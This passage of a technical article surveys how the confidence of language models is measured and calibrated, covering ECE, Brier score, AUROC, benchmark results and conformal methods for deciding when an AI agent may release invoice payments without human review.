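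Ding measured how often a model's repeated answers agree but are wrong. In a graduate course, 53 participants drew 50 answers per question from models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of the results, and 48% of those high-agreement answers were wrong. Keeping only the high-agreement answers would have raised the accuracy of the model's most common answer from 48% to 52%. On several questions, every participant who ran them got the same wrong answer in all 50 samples.

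GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025. Newer models answer more of these questions correctly, but at least one has the same problem. In a smaller test with ten samples per question, Claude Opus 4.7 reached at least 80% agreement on 88% of 48 questions, and 36% of those high-agreement answers were wrong.

Asking a model from another company helps less than it might seem. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 failed the same 15 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them. Ding estimates that about five of the 15 (31%) would have matched by chance. GPT-4.1 and Opus 4.7 matched on 6 of 12, too few questions to rule out chance.

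Some of these answers may have been wrongly counted as errors, because a minority of the questions seem to be ambiguous or have the wrong answer in the key. Part of the agreement also came from the order of the options, since a model that often picks the same letter will agree with itself for reasons unrelated to the science. When Ding shuffled the options, the smaller GPT-4.1-mini kept choosing the same content on only 35% of questions. Both models also picked "D" less often than they should have, regardless of which answer was listed there.

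Fan and colleagues describe the same problem in long answers. For example, a model writing a biography gets the person's profession wrong and then invents a career to fit. Several samples of the biography largely agree, but the answers vary when the model is asked only about the profession in a separate session. Their method therefore turns each claim into short questions and asks these without the surrounding text. This can expose an invented claim that depends on its context, but it won't help if the model gives the same wrong answer to the short question.

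Disagreement between samples is more informative than agreement. If a question has only one answer and ten samples name three different opening years, at least two of those years are wrong. Stopping as soon as the samples reach a consensus can also save money. Ding found that doing so used 60% fewer samples, with no increase in errors.

### Missing knowledge and chance

A model can be uncertain because it lacks information that exists somewhere. Researchers call this epistemic uncertainty, and more information can reduce it. For example, someone could find the supplier's opening year in a company register. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the world itself. Nobody can look up whether a lorry will break down on the way to next month's delivery, so the company can only estimate the risk.

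The scores in this section generally don't distinguish uncertainty that a better source could resolve from uncertainty about an outcome that can't yet be known. Suppose someone asks the model whether the next delivery will be on time, late or cancelled, and ten samples split six, three and one. The semantic entropy is 0.90, the same as for the opening year. The company should search for a better source for the opening year. Further searching may improve the delivery estimate a little, but it will never settle the answer, so ordering early would probably help more.

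Farquhar and colleagues say they don't distinguish between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) classifies semantic entropy as aleatoric, because it measures the spread of answers under one given model and leaves out doubt about whether that model is right. Semantic entropy therefore misses a mistake that the model repeats every time. If a model always answers "1998", its answers have no spread, even when that year is wrong.

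*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) argues that examining a model's internals cannot measure the uncertainty that comes from unreliable tools and changing environments. For example, a payment agent's internal state can't show whether the bank's service will time out in the next minute. The survey also tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a simple baseline that used only the current step number.

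## How calibration and ranking are measured, and how current models do

The AUROC figures in the previous section measure how well a score ranks answers, but a score can rank well and still be badly calibrated, or the reverse. Suppose an AI system answers 100 questions about suppliers, and a clerk finds that 70 of the answers are correct. Two scorers rate the same answers. Scorer A gives every answer 0.70. Scorer B gives each correct answer 0.95 and each wrong one 0.30.

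Scorer A can't separate correct answers from wrong ones because it gives all 100 answers a score of 0.70. A threshold of 0.70 or lower releases all of them, including the 30 wrong ones, and a higher threshold releases none. With scorer B, a threshold of 0.50 releases the 70 correct answers and stops the rest. Yet A gets a perfect result on the most common measure of calibration, and B does not.

### Expected calibration error

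To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), an analyst sorts the answers into bins by score, for instance 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on. In each bin, the analyst compares the average score with the share of answers that are correct. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, acc_b is the share of those in bin b that are correct, and conf_b is their average score.

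All of scorer A's answers fall in one bin, where the average score and the accuracy are both 0.70, so its ECE is 0. Scorer B's answers fall in two bins. In the upper bin, 70 answers score 0.95 and all are correct, a gap of 0.05. In the lower bin, 30 answers score 0.30 and none are correct, a gap of 0.30. B's ECE is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.125.

Expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.214 for Laya, a released model. Laya's average confidence was 0.553 and its accuracy was 0.767, so it was underconfident, although its documentation read as a warning about overconfidence. An underconfident model sends too many good answers to people for review, which is expensive, while an overconfident one lets errors through.

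Subtracting accuracy from average confidence shows whether a scorer is overconfident or underconfident overall, but errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Scorer B's average score is 0.755, only 0.055 above its accuracy, because its scores are too low for correct answers and too high for wrong ones. A reliability curve avoids this problem by plotting accuracy against confidence for each bin. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence (*Wired for Overconfidence*, 2026).

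ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Putting all of scorer B's answers in a single bin would lower its ECE from 0.125 to 0.055. Lin and colleagues warn that such choices can change which of two methods looks better calibrated. Small samples cause errors too. If a bin holds ten answers that all score 0.75, the gap can't be zero even for a perfectly calibrated scorer, because the number of correct answers can't be 7.5.

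ECE is least informative when nearly all answers are right. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) points out that a predictor that always gives high confidence can then have a deceptively low ECE. An example is the agent that gave 98% confidence to every invoice, sound or forged.

### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score is the average squared difference between each score and the outcome:

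Brier = (1/N) × Σ (c_i − y_i)²

Here c_i is the score for answer i, and y_i is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. Scorer A gets 0.7 × 0.30² + 0.3 × 0.70² = 0.21. Scorer B gets 0.7 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.30² = 0.029.

The Brier score, for which lower is better, is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster does best on average by giving its true estimate of the probability. If an answer has a 70% chance of being correct, a stated confidence of 0.70 gives an expected Brier score of 0.21, while a stated confidence of 1.00 gives 0.30.

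The statistician Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier score has three parts:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- Reliability = Σ (n_b / N) × (conf_b − acc_b)². This is calibration error with squared gaps, so lower is better despite the name.
- Resolution = Σ (n_b / N) × (acc_b − acc)², where acc is the accuracy over all answers. It is high if some bins contain mostly correct answers and others mostly wrong ones.
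- Uncertainty = acc × (1 − acc). It depends only on how often the answers are correct, so a scorer can't change it.

The equation is exact if all answers in a bin have the same score, as they do here.

| Measure | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE (lower is better) | 0 | 0.125 |
| Reliability (lower is better) | 0 | 0.029 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0 | 0.210 |
| Uncertainty | 0.210 | 0.210 |
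| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.210 | 0.029 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.5 | 1 |

Scorer B's small calibration error costs it far less than its resolution gains.

In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) found a milder version of this trade-off in real models. They compared three scores on the same 842 test cases, drawn from questions about facts and maths. The models, all from the Qwen2.5 family, have at most 7 billion parameters and got 28% of these cases right.

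| Score | ECE | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement between ten samples | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence had the best ECE and the worst Brier score. After calibration, it stayed close to the models' average accuracy, much as scorer A does. In nine of the ten model-task combinations, it never exceeded 0.50, so a gate with a higher threshold would have released nothing. The ranking by ECE is also fragile, because using ten bins instead of 15 lowers the probe's ECE from 0.050 to 0.034, almost level with stated confidence at 0.033.

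### AUROC, and what rescaling can repair

AUROC is the share of pairs, each made up of one correct and one wrong answer, in which the correct answer has the higher score. A tie counts as half. The 100 supplier answers form 70 × 30 = 2,100 such pairs. Scorer B gives the correct answer a higher score in every pair, so its AUROC is 1. Scorer A gives both answers the same score in every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5. Some papers print a formula that gives no credit for ties, which works only if there are none. Ties are common because models often give the same few confidence scores.

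Two models with nearly the same ECE can differ widely in how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) asked models questions about tables and had them state their confidence. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash had ECEs of 0.234 and 0.235, but AUROCs of 0.522 and 0.812. GPT-4o's Brier score was also 0.234. If a model states 100% confidence for every answer, its ECE and Brier score both equal its error rate, so GPT-4o probably stated close to 100% nearly every time.

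AUROC can also mislead. Lin and colleagues note that if longer answers are wrong more often, a score that mostly tracks length can appear to detect errors.

Rescaling replaces each score with a better-calibrated one, using answers that someone has already marked right or wrong. Platt scaling, a common method, fits an S-shaped curve that converts old scores to new ones. Changing scorer B's 0.95 scores to 1 and its 0.30 scores to 0 reduces both ECE and the Brier score to 0. No similar correction can help scorer A, because any formula that takes only the score as input must turn every 0.70 into the same number.

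Most real scores fall between these extremes. Suppose scorer C gives 0.99 to 80 of the answers, of which 60 are correct, and 0.90 to the other 20, of which 10 are correct. It is badly overconfident, with an ECE of 0.272. Changing 0.99 to 0.75 and 0.90 to 0.50 reduces its ECE to 0. But its AUROC stays at about 0.60, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, which the correction doesn't change. The top group still contains 60 correct answers and 20 wrong ones, so no threshold can select a set of answers of which more than 75% are correct.

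Better ranking requires new information, such as a second score, the type of question or the result of a look-up. Fitting a separate curve for each type of question can improve the ranking, because the original score may not have taken the type into account. A company choosing between two scores for a gate should usually prefer the one that ranks better, because it can correct the calibration afterwards if it has enough labelled answers.

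### ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant and colleagues built ConfidenceBench from 200 multiple-choice questions and kept the questions private so that developers couldn't train on them. There are 50 questions of each of four types: spatial puzzles, exact calculations, single words from well-known books, and facts that people could know only from having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Each of 15 models answered every question three times and stated a probability that its answer was correct.

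Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest Google models in the test, came last with 0.367. Within each family, larger models did better than smaller ones of the same generation. More reasoning helped GPT-5 up to a point. It scored 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high.

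Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected Brier score of someone who guesses at random among four options and always states 25% confidence. Even a perfectly calibrated scorer can do worse than this. Scorer A, which is perfectly calibrated and right 70% of the time, scores 0.21 because its results are harder to predict than those of the guesser, who is wrong three times in four. Brier scores are therefore hard to compare between models with different accuracy. Flash-Lite's result is clearer evidence of miscalibration, because a perfectly calibrated scorer can't do worse than 0.25 at any accuracy.

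Some of the strongest models were underconfident. On the questions about unknowable facts, they tended to state 25% confidence but guessed right more often than that. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question.

### Confidence before and after solving

A system that could predict failure before starting could send hard questions elsewhere and avoid wasted attempts. In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, before each problem, how likely they were to solve it. The models then answered the problem, looked at their own answer and stated their confidence again. The test used 750 trivia questions, 500 maths problems and 400 logic puzzles.

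| Model and task | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, trivia | 0.195 | 0.194 | 0.567 | 0.606 |
| GPT-5.4, maths | 0.381 | 0.315 | 0.719 | 0.751 |
| GPT-5.4, logic | 0.483 | 0.286 | 0.679 | 0.690 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, trivia | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.656 | 0.703 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, maths | 0.188 | 0.108 | 0.500 | 0.791 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic | 0.341 | 0.472 | 0.767 | 0.695 |

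The clearest gain was for Claude on maths, where its confidence ranked the problems no better than chance before it solved them but fairly well afterwards. On logic puzzles, Claude's calibration got worse after it solved them. Many of the other differences are within the margins of error, which are around 0.05 for most of the AUROC figures and 0.09 for Claude on maths.

Even within a single model, the task with better calibration can have worse ranking. GPT-5.4 was much better calibrated on trivia than on maths, but it was better at ranking its maths answers. A company that used ECE alone to decide where to use a gate would pick trivia, where GPT-5.4's confidence did little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

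Kale then translated the tests into Marathi, a language of western India, and found broadly the same pattern of calibration as in English. Calibration was considerably worse on 201 new questions that Marathi speakers wrote about local events. A model's knowledge of the subject therefore seems to affect calibration more than the language of the question does.

### Filling gaps in proofs

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) tested whether 24 models could restore a run of steps removed from each of 200 short proofs. A model could also reply that no valid steps existed, which was true for only seven of the proofs. Software checked every answer, so the results don't depend on a human or LLM judge. The models rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted these to probabilities of 0.05, 0.25, 0.50,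 0.75 and 0.95.

Only GPT-5.2 (0.12), Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.12) and Claude Opus 4.5 (0.13) had an ECE below 0.2. Opus 4.5 filled just 41% of the gaps correctly, so a model can be reasonably well calibrated on a task it often fails. Grok-3 solved 1% of the problems, and its stated confidence was usually off by 70 to 90 percentage points. DeepSeek-V3 wrongly declared more than 150 gaps impossible to fill, with a median confidence of 4 out of 5, and sometimes gave the problem's difficulty as the reason.

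Arkoudas and Batzoglou conclude that simply applying a threshold to stated confidence is unreliable. They are right about the weak models, since a gate that released Grok-3's confident answers would release almost only errors. For the other models, ECE doesn't show whether a threshold would work, partly because the researchers themselves chose the probability assigned to each rating. If a model's answers rated 5 were correct 60% of the time and those rated 4 never were, its ECE would be poor, but a gate that released only the 5s could still be useful.

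### Overconfident on hard questions, underconfident on easy ones

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 in a preregistered study. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. The gap depended on difficulty. The models were overconfident on logic problems from a law-school entrance exam, where they got 58.6% right, but nearly all of them were underconfident on easy science questions and reading tests.

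To vary difficulty without changing the subject, the researchers asked models to guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and an age they had already reached. The models also stated how likely their guess was to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supplied the real probabilities. For the one-year margin, models stated a probability of 34.2% on average, but the real figure was 9.6%. For the 20-year margin, they stated 80.5%, but the real figure was 92.0%.

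The same model can therefore look overconfident or underconfident depending on the mix of questions. A calibration result from a public benchmark is a poor guide to how well calibrated the model will be on a company's invoices, unless the two are about equally hard.

A model's stated confidence also depends on how the request is worded. Ghosh and colleagues asked small models for their confidence both as a number from 0 to 100 and as one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea". The rank correlation between the two was only 0.13, where 1 would mean both ranked the answers in the same order. The number was 90 or higher in 13,121 of 15,000 replies.

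For agents, Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models. Ranking has improved on the customer-service tasks of τ-bench, but not on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks involving web browsing and file handling. Some of the newest models ranked their GAIA results worse than older ones did. Overconfidence also remains. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that in a test on documents, GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time.

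### Does preference training cause overconfidence?

Developers first train a chatbot to predict text, then train it further, partly on people's preferences between pairs of answers. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that the further training can damage calibration. On a set of multiple-choice exam questions, GPT-4's ECE rose from 0.007 before this training to 0.074 after it.

Michael and colleagues suggest preference training as a reason, since it will reward a model for sounding sure if people prefer answers that sound sure. Leng and colleagues, in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2025), found supporting evidence. Reward models, the programs that stand in for human raters during training, gave higher scores to answers with high stated confidence, whether or not the answers were good. Correcting for this in training improved the calibration of two small models and left their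 task performance about the same.

The GPT-4 result is limited as an explanation for today's models because it covers one model from 2023 and the probabilities it assigned to answer options, not confidence stated in words. Ghosh and colleagues planned to compare stated confidence before and after the later training in a 7-billion-parameter model, but couldn't because the version without that training used almost only two of the five labels, "certain" and "no idea". Good calibration is also possible after preference training, since commercial chatbots generally go through it and some did well in the tests above.

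### Must a calibrated model hallucinate?

Kalai and Vempala proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024) that the first stage of training leads to some false statements, even if the training text contains no errors. According to Lin and colleagues' summary, the share of facts that appear only once in the training text sets a lower bound on a calibrated model's hallucination rate about such facts.

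Suppose the training text gives the opening years of many small firms, and 20% of these facts appear exactly once. If so many facts appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all, and a standard statistical estimate is that these missing facts will make up about 20% of future statements. A model that reproduces the real frequency of such statements must therefore write about unseen firms roughly 20% of the time. It can't work out their opening years from the training text, and each firm has many plausible wrong years but only one right one. Nearly all of these statements will therefore be false, so the model will hallucinate close to 20% of the time.

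The proof assumes that the facts are arbitrary, with no pattern that reveals them, and that plausible falsehoods greatly outnumber truths. It doesn't apply to arithmetic, which follows rules, or to facts repeated many times in the training text, so it doesn't explain why a model would invent a citation for a famous court case.

The main objection to applying the result to confidence scores is that the proof uses "calibrated" in a different sense. It refers to how often the model writes each kind of statement, not whether statements scored 0.8 are correct 80% of the time. A chatbot that replies "I don't know" to questions about obscure firms no longer matches the frequencies in its training text, so it can escape the bound. A model can also hallucinate but give the false statement a low, well-calibrated score, which would allow a confidence threshold to block it.

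### Do tests reward guessing?

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that the second stage of training doesn't remove these errors because of how most tests award marks. A correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, more than "I don't know". Developers who train and select models for high marks will end up with models that guess.

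They propose that tests announce a confidence target t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. With probability p of being right, an answer is then worth on average:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive only if the chance of being right, p, is greater than the target, t. With a target of 75%, a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 3. An answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. One with a 60% chance has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so the model should decline to give it.

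The argument assumes that test marks strongly influence training, which is plausible but hard to verify from outside the companies. It also assumes that a model can estimate p. A model with high confidence in a wrong opening year would still answer under the new rules and lose 3 points. Penalties can discourage answers in which a model has low confidence, but they don't supply the missing information.

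Ghosh and colleagues tried a similar rule on their small models, but in the prompt rather than in training. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2, and passing earned 0, so a model should answer if its chance of being right is above two thirds. When the models had stated at least 90% confidence, they still passed 26.8% of the time. Their stated confidence, their decisions to pass, or both must therefore be a poor guide to their chance of being right.

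ConfidenceBench uses the Brier score because it rewards honest confidence, but ffrench-Constant and colleagues note that most benchmarks still focus on accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues think the recent improvement in agents' calibration suggests that developers are already training for it.

### Confidence as a noisy estimate

Preference training and tests that reward guessing could both explain overconfidence, but not why models are underconfident on easy questions. Michael and colleagues offer a simpler explanation from research on people, who show the same pattern. Confidence is a noisy estimate of the chance of being right, so it changes less than accuracy does as questions get harder or easier. If accuracy falls from 95% to 50% while confidence falls only from 90% to 75%, the model is underconfident on the easy questions and overconfident on the hard ones.

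On this account, calibration should improve if confidence responds more to difficulty, and results from the life-expectancy questions support this. Five of the 11 models were reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The correlation between their stated confidence and the real probability averaged 0.94, compared with 0.48 for the other six, and their average ECE was 0.037, compared with 0.150. Both groups guessed ages about equally well, so the reasoning models' advantage was almost entirely in judging how likely their guesses were to be right.

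## Setting a threshold by cost and by statistical guarantee

A company that has chosen a confidence score still needs a threshold for it. The company can compare the cost of a wrong payment with the cost of a review to work out how often payments must be right to justify skipping review. It then needs evidence that the payments it releases without review are right that often.

### The cost of an error and the cost of a review

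Suppose a wrong payment costs L, and a review costs r and always catches the error. If a payment has probability p of being correct, paying it without review costs (1 − p) × L on average. That is cheaper than a review if:

(1 − p) × L < r, or equivalently p > 1 − r/L

For the £5,000 invoice and a £10 review, the threshold is 1 − 10/5,000 = 0.998. If the company can lose only £50, the threshold is 0.8. With a single threshold for every payment, the company would review too many small payments or release too many large ones. L is the loss the company expects after any recovery, so if it usually recovers half of a misdirected £5,000, L is £2,500 and the threshold is 0.996.

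The rule goes back to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 worked out the best trade-off between errors and rejected cases in pattern recognition. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) recounts his result that the slope of the curve of errors against rejections equals the rejection threshold, expressed as a probability of error. For the £5,000 invoice, that threshold is one in 500. Reviewing 500 payments at this point on the curve costs £5,000 and prevents one £5,000 error, so the company breaks even. Reviewing safer payments would cost more than the errors it prevented.

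*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule doesn't require exact probabilities, only a score that puts each case on the correct side of the threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, for example, the rule treats probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 the same way.

Even that can fail. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) warns that Chow's rule isn't appropriate when the scores are estimates from data, as an LLM's are. Suppose payments scored 0.998 are right only 82% of the time. The company expects to lose 0.002 × £5,000 = £10 per payment, but it loses 0.18 × £5,000 = £900 on average. The gap is realistic, since GPT-5.6 Sol was overconfident by a similar amount in the document test described earlier.

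Some payments may also need a review even when the average chance of error is low. Suppose the company releases 900 payments with a 0.05% chance of error and 100 with a 1% chance. The average is 0.145%, below the 0.2% that the cost rule allows. But each of the 100 riskier payments has an expected loss of £50, so reviewing each one for £10 would be worthwhile.

### When a review misses errors

Reviewers don't catch everything. If a review catches a share d of the errors, it saves (1 − p) × d × L on average, and the company should pay without review if:

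p > 1 − r/(d × L)

With d at 0.8, the threshold for the £5,000 invoice falls from 0.998 to 0.9975, and the threshold for the £50 loss falls from 0.8 to 0.75. The thresholds fall because a weaker review is worth less, not because the payments are safer.

The remaining risk can be large. For a £5,000 payment with an 82% chance of being right, a £10 review that catches 80% of errors has a total expected cost of £10 + 0.18 × 0.2 × £5,000 = £190. If a phone call to the supplier costs £40 in staff time but catches 99% of errors, the total is £49. Reviewers also stop some correct payments, and the company should add the cost of those delays to r.

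### Accuracy against coverage

Researchers call this approach selective prediction. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces it from Chow to El-Yaniv and Wiener, who in 2010 formalised the trade-off between risk and coverage. To draw the accuracy–coverage curve, a developer can sort labelled answers by score and lower the threshold one answer at a time.

AUROC poorly reflects the part of the curve that matters for a strict gate. The table shows the share of answers that Alves and Vermeersch could release at three accuracy targets. Their text-based score comes from a program trained on the wording of questions and answers.

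| Score | AUROC | 90% accuracy | 95% accuracy | 97% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.88 | 85.5% | 62.1% | 38.2% |
| Text-based (random forest) | 0.80 | 73.1% | 22.7% | 4.6% |
| Token probability | 0.80 | 71.8% | 15.4% | 8.4% |
| LLM judge | 0.72 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Stated confidence | 0.57 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The text-based score and token probability have the same AUROC, but the text-based score releases more answers at the 95% target and token probability releases more at 97%. AUROC covers the whole ranking, while the number of answers released at a high target depends only on those ranked at the top. The judge also used only 13 different values for 10,705 answers, which left few places to put a threshold.

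A good score also makes reviews more productive. With the probe at the 95% target, 43% of the answers sent to reviewers were wrong, compared with 19% of all answers.

No score, however good, can avoid a minimum amount of abstention. If a share μ of all outputs is wrong and the target error rate is α, Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the smallest share that a gate must hold back as:

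(μ − α) / (1 − α)

In the invented batch of 1,000 payments, 6% were wrong and the gate released payments with a 2% error rate. To reach that rate, a gate with a perfect score would have had to hold 4.1% of the batch, or 41 payments. This gate held 200, so it sent the clerk 159 more. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the small open models in Kotte's test got about 80% of the answers wrong. To reach a 10% error rate, any gate would have to withhold at least 78% of all answers.

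A developer could instead train the model to decline doubtful questions. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compared this with applying a threshold to a fixed model's confidence, and found that the training's apparent advantage came largely from better answers rather than better decisions about when to abstain.

### How many cases a strict threshold needs

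Suppose the company wants to be 95% sure that fewer than 0.2% of its released payments are wrong. It checks n released payments and finds no errors. If the true error rate were p, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p)^n, so the company needs enough cases to make that chance at most 5%:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

For p = 0.002, n is 1,497, or about 1,500. A single error raises the number to 2,371.

| Highest acceptable error rate | Cases needed if none is wrong | Cases needed if one is wrong |
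|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.2% | 1,497 | 2,371 |

If the company finds no errors, the number of payments it must check is roughly 3 divided by the acceptable error rate, or 1,500 for a rate of 0.2%. Only payments that score above the threshold count. If the company receives 500 invoices a month and a fifth of them score above 0.998, it needs 15 months to collect 1,500, and it may have changed the model by then.

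The same calculation works for any number of errors and gives a Clopper–Pearson bound, an upper limit on the true error rate. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses this bound to limit the share of wrong verdicts among the LLM judge verdicts that a gate accepts. The system sends uncertain cases to a second mode of evaluation before abstaining, which increased coverage compared with a single mode.

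The company has to choose the threshold before it looks at these payments. If it tries 50 thresholds on the same data and keeps the best, it may pick one that did well by luck. Alves and Vermeersch used one of their weaker scores to choose a threshold for 97% accuracy, but accuracy on held-out answers was 94.2%. The error rate was 5.8%, nearly twice the intended 3%.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past errors to set a limit on future ones, without assuming that the model's probabilities are right. Suppose an AI system predicts how many days each delivery will take, and the company wants a range that contains the true number at least 90% of the time.

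1. Collect n past deliveries that played no part in training the system, say 99. These are the calibration cases.
2. For each one, record how many days the prediction was off.
3. Sort these errors from smallest to largest and take the one in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, where α is the acceptable failure rate. Here that is 100 × 0.9, the 90th. Suppose it is four days.
4. For the next delivery, report the prediction plus or minus four days.

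The argument for why this works is short. If the new delivery is like the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. The chance that it is among the smallest 90 is therefore 90%. The method needs only exchangeability, which means that every order of the cases, old and new, is equally likely. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) gives the resulting limits, where C is the reported range or set:

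1 − α ≤ P(the truth is in C) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

When the answer is one of several options rather than a number, the method produces a set of options, and a gate can use the size of that set. For example, if an invoice could belong to any of three suppliers with similar names, the agent acts only when the set contains one supplier, and otherwise asks a clerk. But the 90% guarantee applies to all invoices together. If half of them produce a set with one supplier, all of the failures could be in that half, and the agent would then pay the wrong supplier on 20% of the invoices it handled alone.

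### Removing doubtful claims from long answers

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) adapts the method to long answers. Its software deletes the claims most likely to be false instead of holding the whole answer.

The software splits each calibration answer into claims and scores them, and a person marks each claim right or wrong. The answer's safe threshold is the lowest one that removes every false claim, provided every higher threshold does too. The example below is an invented note on a supplier.

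| Claim | Score | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| It makes chairs | 0.95 | Yes |
| It is based in Leeds | 0.90 | Yes |
| It opened in 1998 | 0.70 | No |
| It employs 40 people | 0.55 | Yes |

The safe threshold is just above 0.70. It removes the wrong opening year but also the correct claim about employees. With 99 calibration notes and a 90% target, the software takes the 90th lowest of the 99 safe thresholds and deletes every claim in new notes that scores below that threshold. By the same ranking argument as before, a new note then has at least a 90% chance of containing no false claim.

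Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, using 50 prompts from each of three datasets. They checked the claims themselves after finding many errors in earlier labels from crowd workers. For biographies, removing about half of the claims raised the share of answers with no false claim from under a third to about 80%. For ordinary search questions, removing a quarter of the claims raised that share by about 15 percentage points. They scored each claim by how often it reappeared in five other answers to the same prompt, so a mistake that GPT-4 repeated every time could stay in the answer.

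### Conformal risk control

One false claim about an opening year and ten false claims about bank details count as the same failure in that method. Conformal risk control instead limits the average of a loss, a number that measures how bad each outcome is. For a loss between 0 and 1, the company calculates the average loss on n calibration cases at each threshold and picks the lowest threshold at which:

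(n × average loss + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The extra 1 in the numerator allows for the worst possible result on the next case. Suppose the loss is 1 when the gate releases a wrong payment and 0 otherwise. With 999 calibration payments and a target of 2%, the threshold may let the gate release at most 19 wrong ones.

This limits wrong releases as a share of all payments. If the gate releases only a tenth of the payments, wrong releases could still make up 20% of the released payments.

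The company would rather limit the error rate among released payments, but this method can't do that directly. It requires a loss that never rises as the threshold gets stricter, and this error rate can rise. If a gate releases 50 payments and one is wrong, the rate is 2%. A stricter threshold might exclude ten correct payments and keep the wrong one, raising the rate to 2.5%. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) notes that the original method can fail arbitrarily badly with such losses. It extends the method to cover them, but the guarantee is looser if small changes in the calibration data can greatly change the threshold.

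*LEC* (2025) tries to control this error rate by picking the lowest threshold at which the calibration cases meet a slightly tightened target. In one test with a 5% target, 4.97% of the accepted answers were wrong on average. But *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives a case in which the rule's error rate exceeds the target, even though the calibration cases and the new case come from the same source. The rule may still work well on most real data, as it did in *LEC*'s experiments, but it lacks the general guarantee it seemed to have.

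Wang and colleagues fix this by starting from a cautious threshold tested on separate data. They then lower it only far enough to release a limited number of further answers. The gain is small when the starting threshold only just meets the target.

### Learn then Test

A company could use Learn then Test to control the error rate among the payments it releases, because the method doesn't need a loss that falls steadily. It treats the choice of a threshold as a series of hypothesis tests, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-based Code Generation* (2026) describes.

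1. List the candidate thresholds in advance, from strictest to most lenient.
2. Set the highest acceptable error rate, say 2%, and the acceptable chance of a wrong conclusion, say 5%.
3. Starting with the strictest threshold, calculate how likely it would be to see so few errors if the true rate were 2%. If the chance is 5% or less, the threshold passes.
4. Stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed. If none passed, send everything to review.

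| Threshold | Released | Wrong | Chance of so few errors at a true rate of 2% | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 200 | 0 | 1.8% | Pass |
| 0.99 | 300 | 1 | 1.7% | Pass |
| 0.98 | 450 | 5 | 11.3% | Fail |

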